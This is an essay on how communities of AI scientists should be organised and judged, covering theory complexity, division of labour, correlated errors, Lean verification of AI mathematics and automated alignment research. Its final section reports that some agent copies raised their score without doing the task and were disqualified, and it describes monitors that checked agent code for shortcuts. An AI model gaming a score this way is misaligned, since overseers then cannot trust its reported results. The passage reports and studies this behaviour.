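The finding that language models build elaborate theories has two competing explanations. One is that the models can process much more information than people can, so complexity causes them little difficulty. Li and colleagues lean towards this view, though they call it speculation and didn't measure processing capacity. The other is that training taught the models to give answers people prefer. Developers often finish training a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer and adjusting the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. If raters are impressed by a theory with many mechanisms, the model will learn to supply many mechanisms, and its preference for complexity would then be an exaggerated version of theirs.

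The ratings in the inequality study fit the second explanation. The raters scored clarity, causal reasoning, theoretical depth, creativity and persuasiveness, but not simplicity or accuracy. Anyone seeking a high score would have had good reason to add another mechanism, and more complex theories scored higher. If models received similar feedback during training, they would have learned to write such theories before the study began.

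GPT-5.5 and the professors judged the theories similarly, with a correlation of 0.82, which also suggests that the model wasn't applying standards of its own. But this evidence is weaker than the correlation implies, because both followed the same instructions about what to reward.

The people in the comparison may have written short theories because typing is tiring and the survey was long, rather than because they value simplicity. Li and colleagues suggest that people's limited capacity for thinking may limit needless complexity. If so, the difference between the groups reflects the effort of writing a theory more than any standard for judging one.

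An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would start with a model that has read human text but hasn't yet been adjusted to people's ratings, and make three copies of it:

- The first learns from ordinary human ratings.
- The second learns from raters who mark a theory down for every concept it doesn't need.
- The third gets a reward only when its theory's predictions come true.

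All three copies would then build theories of simulated worlds, with the same word limit. Some worlds would have two hidden causes and others eight, so the researchers would know how complicated the right theory was. If only the first copy kept proposing eight causes in the two-cause worlds, its tendency to build elaborate theories would have come from the ratings. If all three did, the explanation would have to be something they shared. The researchers could then repeat the test with larger and smaller models to see whether the tendency increased with processing capacity.

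All three copies would still have been trained on human text, which might reflect the same preference. To check for this influence, the researchers could add a fourth learner trained only on simulated data, like the networks used to study springs and pendulums. It couldn't explain its theories in words, but the researchers could count the causes in them.

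## What does a community of artificial scientists need beyond good theories?

A standard that works well for one scientist can work badly for a group. If a thousand artificial scientists had the same evidence, weighed the virtues in the same sensible way and made no mistakes, they would all choose the same theory, and none would work on its rivals. Kuhn saw a similar danger if human scientists all followed one algorithm, because they would all switch theories at the same moment. He thought science benefits when reasonable scientists disagree, since a new theory needs supporters to develop it before anyone can tell how good it is.

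### Kitcher's division of cognitive labour

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses eighteenth-century chemistry to illustrate the problem. Chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston until Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry replaced that theory. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, all of them would work on phlogiston that morning and none of them would once the news spread. Kitcher calls such a community irrational, even though each chemist in it would be rational. It should keep people working on both theories when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

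He works out the best division of labour for a simpler case, in which N chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. He assumes that at most one method will succeed. In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people using it is

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new worker adds less than the one before. If the two methods have prospects p₁ and p₂, the community does best when the number of chemists using method I is

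n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, k = 0.05, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the formula assigns only 57 chemists to method I, even though everyone agrees that it is twice as promising.

| How the chemists choose | Method I | Method II | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| A planner finds the best division | 57 | 43 | 83% |
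| Everyone tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

In the last row, the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When all 100 use method I, each has a 0.6 per cent chance. A chemist who switched to method II would be the only one using it and would have a 1.5 per cent chance, so she should switch. Others should follow until nobody can gain by switching, at which point the community does nearly as well as it would under perfect planning.

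Ambition doesn't always work so well. If method II needs a critical mass of workers before it produces anything, a chemist who switches alone gains nothing, and everyone may stay on method I. Kitcher notes that laboratory directors can solve this by taking their staff with them. His prize-seekers also need to know how promising each method is and how many people are using it, which he admits is an idealisation. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his research, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens, and that the models' behaviour then changed qualitatively.

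AI agents have no careers to risk, so an operator could assign 57 of them to one method and 43 to the other. But the operator would have to estimate how promising the methods are, and a bad estimate would affect the whole community. The operator could instead imitate the prize by dividing a fixed reward among the agents that used the successful method. The worst policy would be to let each agent use the method it thinks best, because copies of one model would probably all choose the same one.

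### How fast agreement can lock in an error

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living there, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for discovering that it is the main cause of ulcers. The researchers who believed Palmer were being reasonable, since his study was large and careful.

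The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case in 2010 to introduce a model of how a community can abandon a good idea too soon. The model works as follows:

1. Each agent starts with its own randomly chosen beliefs about how often each of two methods works.
2. It uses the method it thinks better 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. It shares the count with its neighbours in a network, and every agent updates its beliefs on all the counts it has seen.
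4. The agents repeat this for 10,000 rounds, and Zollman checks whether they have all settled on the better method.

An agent's belief about a method consists of two numbers, α and β, and the agent expects the method to work α/(α + β) of the time. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. Consider an agent that starts with α = 1 and β = 3 for method A, and with α = 3 and β = 1 for method B. It expects A to work 25 per cent of the time and B 75 per cent. It is right about B, but A actually works 80 per cent of the time. The agent uses B 1,000 times and succeeds 750 times, so its estimate for B becomes 753/1,004, which is still 75 per cent. Its estimate for A stays at 25 per cent because it never tried A. If it works alone, it will probably use the worse method forever.

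If an agent wrongly abandons the better of two methods, a neighbour that uses it can correct the mistake by sharing its results. But shared results can also mislead. In Zollman's simulations the better method works 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent, so even 1,000 attempts are often misleading. If every agent sees every result, an unlucky run with the better method can lead all of them to drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the error.

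Zollman also arranged the agents in a ring, where each hears only from the two beside it. The ring was slower but found the better method more often, because some agents kept using that method before discouraging results about it reached them. Stubbornness had a similar effect. When the agents' starting beliefs were very hard to change, the fully connected group did best, while agents in a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that communities need transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test of each option and then ends.

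### Does less communication really help?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. The ring's advantage appeared only when the problem was hard because the group was small, each agent collected little data per round, or the two methods were almost equally good. With six agents, the ring was only about 2 percentage points more reliable when the better method worked 51 per cent of the time, and the advantage vanished at 53 per cent. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

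*Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changes several of the model's other assumptions and finds that the effect of communication depends heavily on context. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against reducing communication, and recommend collecting more data or having agents test the option they think is worse. They accept that transient diversity helps, because that result held across the models.

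Testing the less favoured option may be easier for machines than for people. A young scientist who spends a tenth of her time on a method she expects to fail may damage her career, but an operator can reserve a tenth of a machine community's experiments for such methods. In a related model that Rosenstock and colleagues describe, agents that frequently explored did better when they all shared results with one another.

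Restricting communication looks less promising for copies of a single model, because it works by preserving differences between agents and copies may have few. If all of them start by believing that method A works 25 per cent of the time and method B 75 per cent, none will try A, whether each shares results with only its two neighbours or with everyone.

### Why many copies may be worth little more than one

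Larger groups did better in these simulations because each agent collected independent data. Groups gain much less when their members make the same mistakes. Suppose N inquirers estimate the same quantity. Each inquirer's errors average zero over many estimates, with variance σ² (the average squared error). Let ρ be the correlation between any two inquirers' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

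The variance of the sum of the estimates is Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The part divided by N shrinks as the group grows, but ρσ² doesn't. The table compares groups of 25, using illustrative correlations, not measurements of real models or people.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent inquirers |
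|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04σ² | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.232σ² | about 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.616σ² | about 1.6 |

Increasing the last group from 25 to a million would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.6, any number of inquirers is equivalent to at most 1.67 independent ones. Correlated errors may explain why averaging helped people more than it helped models on single features in the inequality study.

The formula also implies that the best individual models may not form the best group. If 25 similar models each have a typical error of 10 units, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a typical error of 7.8. If 25 more varied models each have a typical error of 16 units, but a correlation of only 0.2, their average has a typical error of 7.7. A laboratory that tested the models one at a time would choose the first group, even though the second group's average is slightly more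 accurate.

### Evidence that AI use goes with narrower research

The largest study of whether AI narrows science concerns tools that people use rather than artificial scientists. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957 papers (0.75 per cent) as using AI, and its F1 score against experts' labels was 0.875.

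Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper's content as 768 numbers, so that similar papers lie close together, and measured how wide a region each batch of papers covered. The median region was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields. The study also reports that AI adoption reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22 per cent.

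Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major factor in which topics scientists used AI to study, while a topic's original impact and funding priority hardly mattered. It is reasonable for one scientist to choose a project because data are plentiful, but if everyone does, subjects with little data may get less attention however important they are.

They claim in their abstract that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that science studies, which is more than their comparison shows. AI papers could be less varied than other papers while science as a whole covered as many topics as before, or more, particularly since AI papers make up under 1 per cent of the total. Some of the similarity between AI papers may also come from the vocabulary of AI methods rather than from their topics. Most of the data predate large language models, and they call their results for recent generative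 AI preliminary.

Heidari and Mohseni cite a related warning from Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who fear that AI will create methodological monocultures, in which most researchers use the same few methods. A farm that grows one variety of wheat may be productive until a disease arrives that the variety can't resist. In science, the equivalent is a mistake that a popular method can't detect. If many laboratories all made that mistake, researchers might read their agreement as strong confirmation.

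An Asimov Press essay raises concerns about concepts as well as methods. It uses the term "hypernormal science" for research that keeps getting better at prediction within existing models while becoming less able to ask new kinds of question. Its example is the Automated Mathematician, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s. The program reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its discoveries were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into it. An AI trained on Farr's cholera records would face a similar limit.

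The risk is greater if the whole community judges theories by how well they predict now. The essay notes that Darwin proposed natural selection before anyone understood heredity, and that his own later account of heredity was wrong. Kitcher's example is continental drift. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing it in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out. A community that gave all its computing power to the best current predictor would have dropped both theories early. The essay treats this as a problem with how developers train AI, but a community could also reduce the risk by reserving resources for theories that haven't yet had time to improve.

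### Can people engineer diversity?

Developers can reply that they control how much artificial scientists differ. They could build a community from different models, train them on different data, start them from different hypotheses or reward them for different things.

Some of these changes probably matter more than others. In the experiment by Fu, Liu and Tegmark, networks that started from different random numbers mostly learned the same theory, but the order of their training data affected which theory they learned. Using models from several companies may not be enough either, since the language models in the inequality study came from seven developers and still wrote similar theories.

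In *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) tested different rewards in a simulation, though with simple programmed agents rather than AI systems. In the main version, 30 agents looked for a good research approach, made up of ten choices between two options. The value of each choice depended on five others. At each step, an agent changed one choice, kept the change if it improved the score, then looked at what other agents had found. In diverse communities, agents could score the same approach differently.

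Moderately diverse communities did better than uniform ones, but only when every agent told all the others about everything it tried, including what it rejected. The threshold was a diversity setting of about 0.3, where 0 means that the agents agree on every score and 1 means that they may disagree about any of them. Uniform communities were still ahead for the first 30 or 40 steps. When agents shared only their favourite approaches, an agent might discard something that another would have valued highly, and nobody else would hear of it.

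Machines could meet the sharing condition more easily than people, who rarely publish their failed attempts. But Michelini and Osorio measured success by how highly each agent scored its own approach by its own standards. A community whose members were all satisfied with different theories would do well on this measure even if most of the theories were false. The result therefore supports diverse rewards as a way of exploring, but doesn't show that they lead to more accurate conclusions.

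A direct way to test whether a community of AI agents is usefully diverse would be to give the agents many problems with known answers and measure the correlation between their errors. If training them on different data lowered the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the individual agents much worse, the diversity would be worth having. If the agents wrote very different explanations but kept making the same errors, they would differ only in style.

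The timing of diversity may matter too. In *Challenging the Consensus*, Heydari Fard simulated communities in which a minority of like-minded members cluster together. Clustering made little difference while the community was still searching for answers, but had a large effect once a majority had formed an opinion. If the same holds for AI agents, operators could let all agents share results at first, then set up a separate group of dissenters when most start to agree.

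### Norms of criticism for agents that can be copied

Diversity does little good if nobody acts on disagreement. Longino holds that scientific objectivity comes from critical exchange within a diverse community, and she sets out four norms for it: venues for criticism, responsiveness to criticism, public standards, and a tempered equality of intellectual authority. The sociologist Robert Merton had earlier named organised scepticism as one of the norms of science, meaning that the community doubts claims until they survive scrutiny. All these norms were written for people, who differ from one another, cannot be copied, and care what their colleagues think of them.

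Human scientists criticise each other in journals and at conferences, where space is limited. A thousand agents could post ten thousand objections in an hour, so giving them somewhere to post would not be enough. To meet Longino's norm that a community provide venues for criticism, it would have to give critics the data, the code and a record of failed attempts, and reserve some computing power for rerunning disputed analyses. It would also need a way to stop copies of the same agent from repeating a weak objection so often that a good one goes unnoticed.

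Responding well to criticism means changing a claim when an objection is sound and keeping it when the objection is not. An agent that rewrites its theory after every comment fails this norm as clearly as one that never changes anything. People could test whether agents meet it by giving them a mixture of sound and spurious objections. An agent may also accept a correction in one conversation while its copies keep repeating the error, so the correction has to be attached to the claim, where every later agent will find it. A wrong correction would then reach every agent just as quickly, so the record should keep the original claim and its evidence.

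Agents with the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) may judge theories identically without having public standards in Longino's sense. In her account, critics must be able to appeal to a standard and argue about it, which they can't do if it exists only as a pattern in a network. A written rule that agents must report how many analyses they tried would qualify if both people and agents could cite it and propose changes to it.

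Equality of intellectual authority means that arguments, rather than power, should settle disputes, although expertise still counts. If each agent had one vote, a company could easily violate this norm by running more copies of its model to win a dispute. A fairer rule would give all copies of one model close to a single vote, and give more weight to agreement between systems whose errors are weakly correlated.

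Counting copies fairly would not help people who can't take part. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, in *Responsible AI for Research*, point out that often only the most powerful companies and a few prestigious institutions have the computing power to develop large AI models. They use Longino's work to argue that including more communities is a scientific requirement as well as an ethical one. A community of artificial scientists could satisfy the norm among its own agents and still violate it by excluding the people best placed to notice a mistaken assumption.

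Merton's norm of organised scepticism requires critics who can see what the author missed. If three reviewers each check 100 papers containing a serious error, and each misses a fifth of the errors independently, about one faulty paper will get past all three. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same errors, 20 will. So review by copies of the author hardly counts as organised scepticism, however many copies there are. At least some reviewers should have different training or evidence, and the community should check how often they catch errors that others missed.

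Human scepticism also relies on reputation, because scientists lose standing when others expose their errors and can gain it by exposing someone else's. Heidari and Mohseni observe that current AI systems have no reputation at stake when they make claims, and that a community can't sanction them as it does human members, though it can hold their developers to account. A community could keep a public record for each version of a model and recheck that version's earlier results when it makes a serious error. Even if the record didn't influence the model, it would warn users and give the developer a reason to prevent errors.

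## How can people evaluate a science that follows different standards?

Of the two theories of a disease discussed earlier, the short one has six variables and the long one has four hundred. Suppose the hospital team deducts 0.01 points for each variable in a theory, while the artificial scientist deducts only 0.001.

| | Short theory | Long theory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (%) | 90 | 93 |
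| Team's score | 89.94 | 89.0 |
| Machine's score | 89.99 | 92.6 |

Each side's standard favours its own theory. Comparing which penalty has picked better theories in the past would not settle which penalty is better, because each side would use its own penalty to judge those theories. Kuhn described this circularity in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where rival groups of scientists each use their own framework to argue for it.

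People evaluating an unfamiliar machine science can't always trust their own standard. If the long theory is right for 93 per cent of patients, rejecting it means 30 more wrong predictions per thousand. They can't simply trust the machine's standard either, because the machine's high rating of its own theories is no evidence for them.

### Laudan's answer

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed that theories, methods and aims can each give scientists a reason to change the others. Scientists whose aims differ can therefore draw on theories and methods to argue about those aims. Many philosophers had thought that scientists settle disputes about theories by appealing to methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to aims, but have nothing to appeal to when their aims differ.

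Doctors discovered that patients often improve just because they believe they have had a treatment, and that a doctor's hopes can affect what the doctor reports. After that, a good drug trial had to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. The doctors still aimed to find out which drugs work, but these discoveries about the world had changed their method.

Laudan thought people could criticise aims too. They can object that an aim is utopian, because nobody can achieve it or tell whether they have, or that scientists profess one aim while their work pursues another. In the eighteenth century, many followers of Newton said they accepted only what they could derive from observation, yet some of the most successful theories of the time were about invisible fluids and particles. Scientists eventually changed what they professed and allowed hypotheses about unobservable things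 if their consequences turned out to be true.

In the hospital case, if the team mainly aims to predict correctly but its penalty keeps selecting theories that predict worse, the team has a reason of its own to lower the penalty. If the long theory fails when doctors use it at another hospital, that is a similar reason to raise the machine's penalty.

John Worrall objected in 1988 that if scientists can revise every method, they have no fixed standard for judging whether a revision is an improvement. Laudan replied that scientists never revise everything at once, so they always have something to judge a change by. That works within one community, but two communities could each have consistent aims, methods and theories and still disagree with each other. To judge between them, we need tests that both have reason to care about, given their own aims, and whose results both can interpret without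 relying on the disputed virtues.

### Five tests that both sides can accept

Both sides can deposit forecasts with a third party before anyone knows the outcome. Neither can then adjust its theory to fit, and the answer can't have been in a model's training data. Both sides have to register every forecast, or they could publish only their successes. In the hospital, only patients about whom the theories disagree can help show which theory predicts better. If the theories disagree about 7 patients in every 100, and the long theory is right about 5 of these and the short one about 2, the hospital would need about 600 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the difference isn't luck. If the disease takes ten years to develop, the hospital would also have to wait that long. Forecasts can't test a theory about a past event that left no further evidence, though a theory about the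 past can often predict what the next excavation will find.

A working intervention shows that the outcome depends on the thing someone changed. If a machine claims that lowering a certain protein stops a disease, doctors can lower it in a randomly chosen half of a group of patients and compare the two halves. The result counts however strange the machine's reasoning was, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was right. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to sailors with scurvy, and they recovered quickly, but he blamed the disease on blocked perspiration rather than a missing nutrient. Trials are also expensive and can harm people, and in much of astronomy and history nobody can intervene.

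Independent replication guards against a bug or a lucky sample in one team's work. The second team should use different equipment and, if AI systems do the work, a model that tends to make different mistakes. Two teams with separate detectors announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but both used the same accelerator, because a second one would have cost billions. Replication can't rule out an error that both teams share. Outsiders also can't rerun a model that a company keeps private, even if the company publishes details of how it was used. AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, asks AI companies for such details in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), including the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.

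In mathematics, a program can check that a proof's conclusion follows from the axioms, but the proof must first be translated into a formal language, which makes it much longer. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages of a reference work on algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of code, or roughly 2,000 lines a page. A program can't check claims about the world this way. A proof that a set of equations implies an epidemic will peak in March doesn't show that the real epidemic follows those equations.

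Of the five, only simulated worlds test standards directly, because the people who write a world's laws know which theory is true. They could apply the team's penalty and the machine's penalty to a thousand simulated diseases and count how often each selected the right theory. But the result would depend on which diseases they simulated. The heavy penalty would probably do better if most had six causes, and the light one if most had hundreds. The test takes computing time and careful design, and nobody can build a realistic version for a subject they know little about.

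If both theories pass every available test, the doctors, like the ecologist with her thousand lakes, may still reasonably prefer the short one because it is easier to use.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Mathematics was the first field where people had to judge AI results on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

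A Lean file states a theorem formally and gives instructions for proving it. The software expands the instructions into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" or adding an extra axiom, so readers should confirm that the final version contains neither.

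The kernel could have a bug. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to appear in two of them. The article reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, which someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read. The next day the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

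People can trust the result without reading all those lines, but someone has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. The kernel checks that the formal statement is true, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 is −2 for integers, but by convention it is 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which have no negatives. Lean will therefore accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of 0. A mistake in a theorem's conditions can do more damage. If a theorem is about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept any conclusion about those numbers, because no such numbers exist. Two long definitions that contradict each other can have the same effect, and the mistake is harder to spot.

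### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Even if the theorem is the right one, the Lean proof may differ from the proof in the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an OpenAI model a written proof that relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. That factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. The model found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a Lean proof that passed the check. A reader who heard only that Lean had verified the proof could still believe that the written proof was correct.

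The same thing happened with a much more important result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The company's proof that smooth solutions can break down came with a version in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some intermediate steps don't match. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five, so what Lean checked is weaker than what the paper claims. The Lean version of another estimate has a different formula and argument.

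Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but object that it doesn't verify the paper's written proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would be fine for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians also take techniques and intermediate results from papers, and anyone who borrowed the four-derivative estimate would be relying on something that Lean hadn't checked.

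Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because ordinary mathematical writing can be ambiguous in unlimited ways. This worst-case result rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly, but experts can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as the three of them did.

### What experts have found in the manuscripts

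OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

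These numbers are small, but they cover only the errors people had found in the first days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

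The failures matter because a reviewer who sees more wrong proofs will probably accept more of them. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 400 and writes a wrong but plausible proof for each of the other 3,600. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and catches 95 per cent of the wrong ones will accept 180 wrong proofs. That is 31 per cent of the 580 accepted. If the model had attempted only the 400 problems it could solve, none of the accepted proofs would be wrong. OpenAI's model may well report that it has no solution instead of writing a wrong proof. But outsiders who don't know how many attempts failed can't estimate how many of the unchecked results to doubt. The number of failed attempts makes no difference to a result with a sound Lean proof.

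Experts have also struggled to read some of the papers. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Infobae reports that another mathematician, Hector Pasten, thought the papers he looked at cited other people better than OpenAI's earlier work did.

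Later that month OpenAI announced three more results, and what outsiders could check depended on what it released. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The company published the argument and a Lean proof, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis joined a group to examine them. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the group stressed that taking part did not mean certifying the result. Another was a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI gave it only to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, so no one else can test it yet.

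### Is a correct proof enough?

The American mathematician William Thurston thought that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he discussed the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a long computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why it was true.

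Thurston had also seen proofs arrive faster than other mathematicians could understand them. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Thurston thought they left partly because his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from, and partly because people felt he was solving all the problems that remained. In his later work on geometry he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many people joined in.

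The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, takes a similar view of the importance of human understanding, as does the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. The Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

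The opposing view is that a correct proof is enough, because people can then use the theorem. Mathematicians already rely on proofs they haven't read. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles, and most people who use it have read little of the proof. One of OpenAI's October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, illustrates both sides of the argument. In an interview with the Financial Times, relayed in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work by removing technical complications, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

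Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun a proof check in Lean, so relying on one need not be blind trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority", and that he doesn't know a result is true until he has convinced himself. He is right that believing a checked theorem is different from seeing why it holds. But someone who trusts a journal's referees also appeals to authority, and can't repeat their work in an afternoon.

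A correct proof therefore seems to be enough reason to rely on a theorem, provided someone has checked the theorem's statement. It isn't enough for Thurston's broader aims, such as finding the next theorem and teaching students, which also require understanding. Mathematicians could once reward the first proof of a theorem and usually get understanding as well, because the person who proved it nearly always understood the proof.

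Now that AI can produce proofs, some mathematicians want to change what their field rewards. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which 32 mathematicians produced after a two-day meeting, says the field will have to stop placing most value on being first, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It recommends giving credit for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. Laudan's model describes this situation well. A new method has exposed a gap between the aim mathematicians profess and the one their careers reward, and some want to revise the rewards to match the professed aim.

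### Automated alignment researchers

A computer can check the proof of a theorem, but most research has no equivalent check. The next best thing is a task with a numerical score. Anthropic chose one to test whether AI systems could do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment, published in April, on how a weak AI model can teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

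The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model after weak teaching − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model could get 80, a PGR of 0 means the strong model has stayed at 60 and a PGR of 1 means it has reached 80. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods and reached 0.23, or 64.6 per cent in this example. Anthropic then set up nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing results, and a server that scored each idea. After five days the best method had a PGR of 0.97, or 79.4 per cent.

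The two sides didn't put in equal effort. The nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112 hours. But people can accept the score without understanding or liking the method.

Anthropic then tested the agents' best methods, which they had developed on conversation tasks, on new data from mathematics and coding. The top method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. When the researchers applied the top method to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tried only one idea in this test and scored it in a simple way, so a better trial might have found a benefit. Still, they noted that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular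 models and data they had. Some agents also raised the score without doing the task, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

In August a larger follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, addressed several of these weaknesses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. They measured each kind with three to five tests. For each test they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the agent's method had covered, and then they took the geometric mean, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only some of the tests. A method that covered 0.9 of the distance on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

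Agents had to write a short paper explaining each method before they saw its results, and they couldn't change the paper afterwards. One monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The researchers also kept one test for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one test instead of several, their methods did not carry over.

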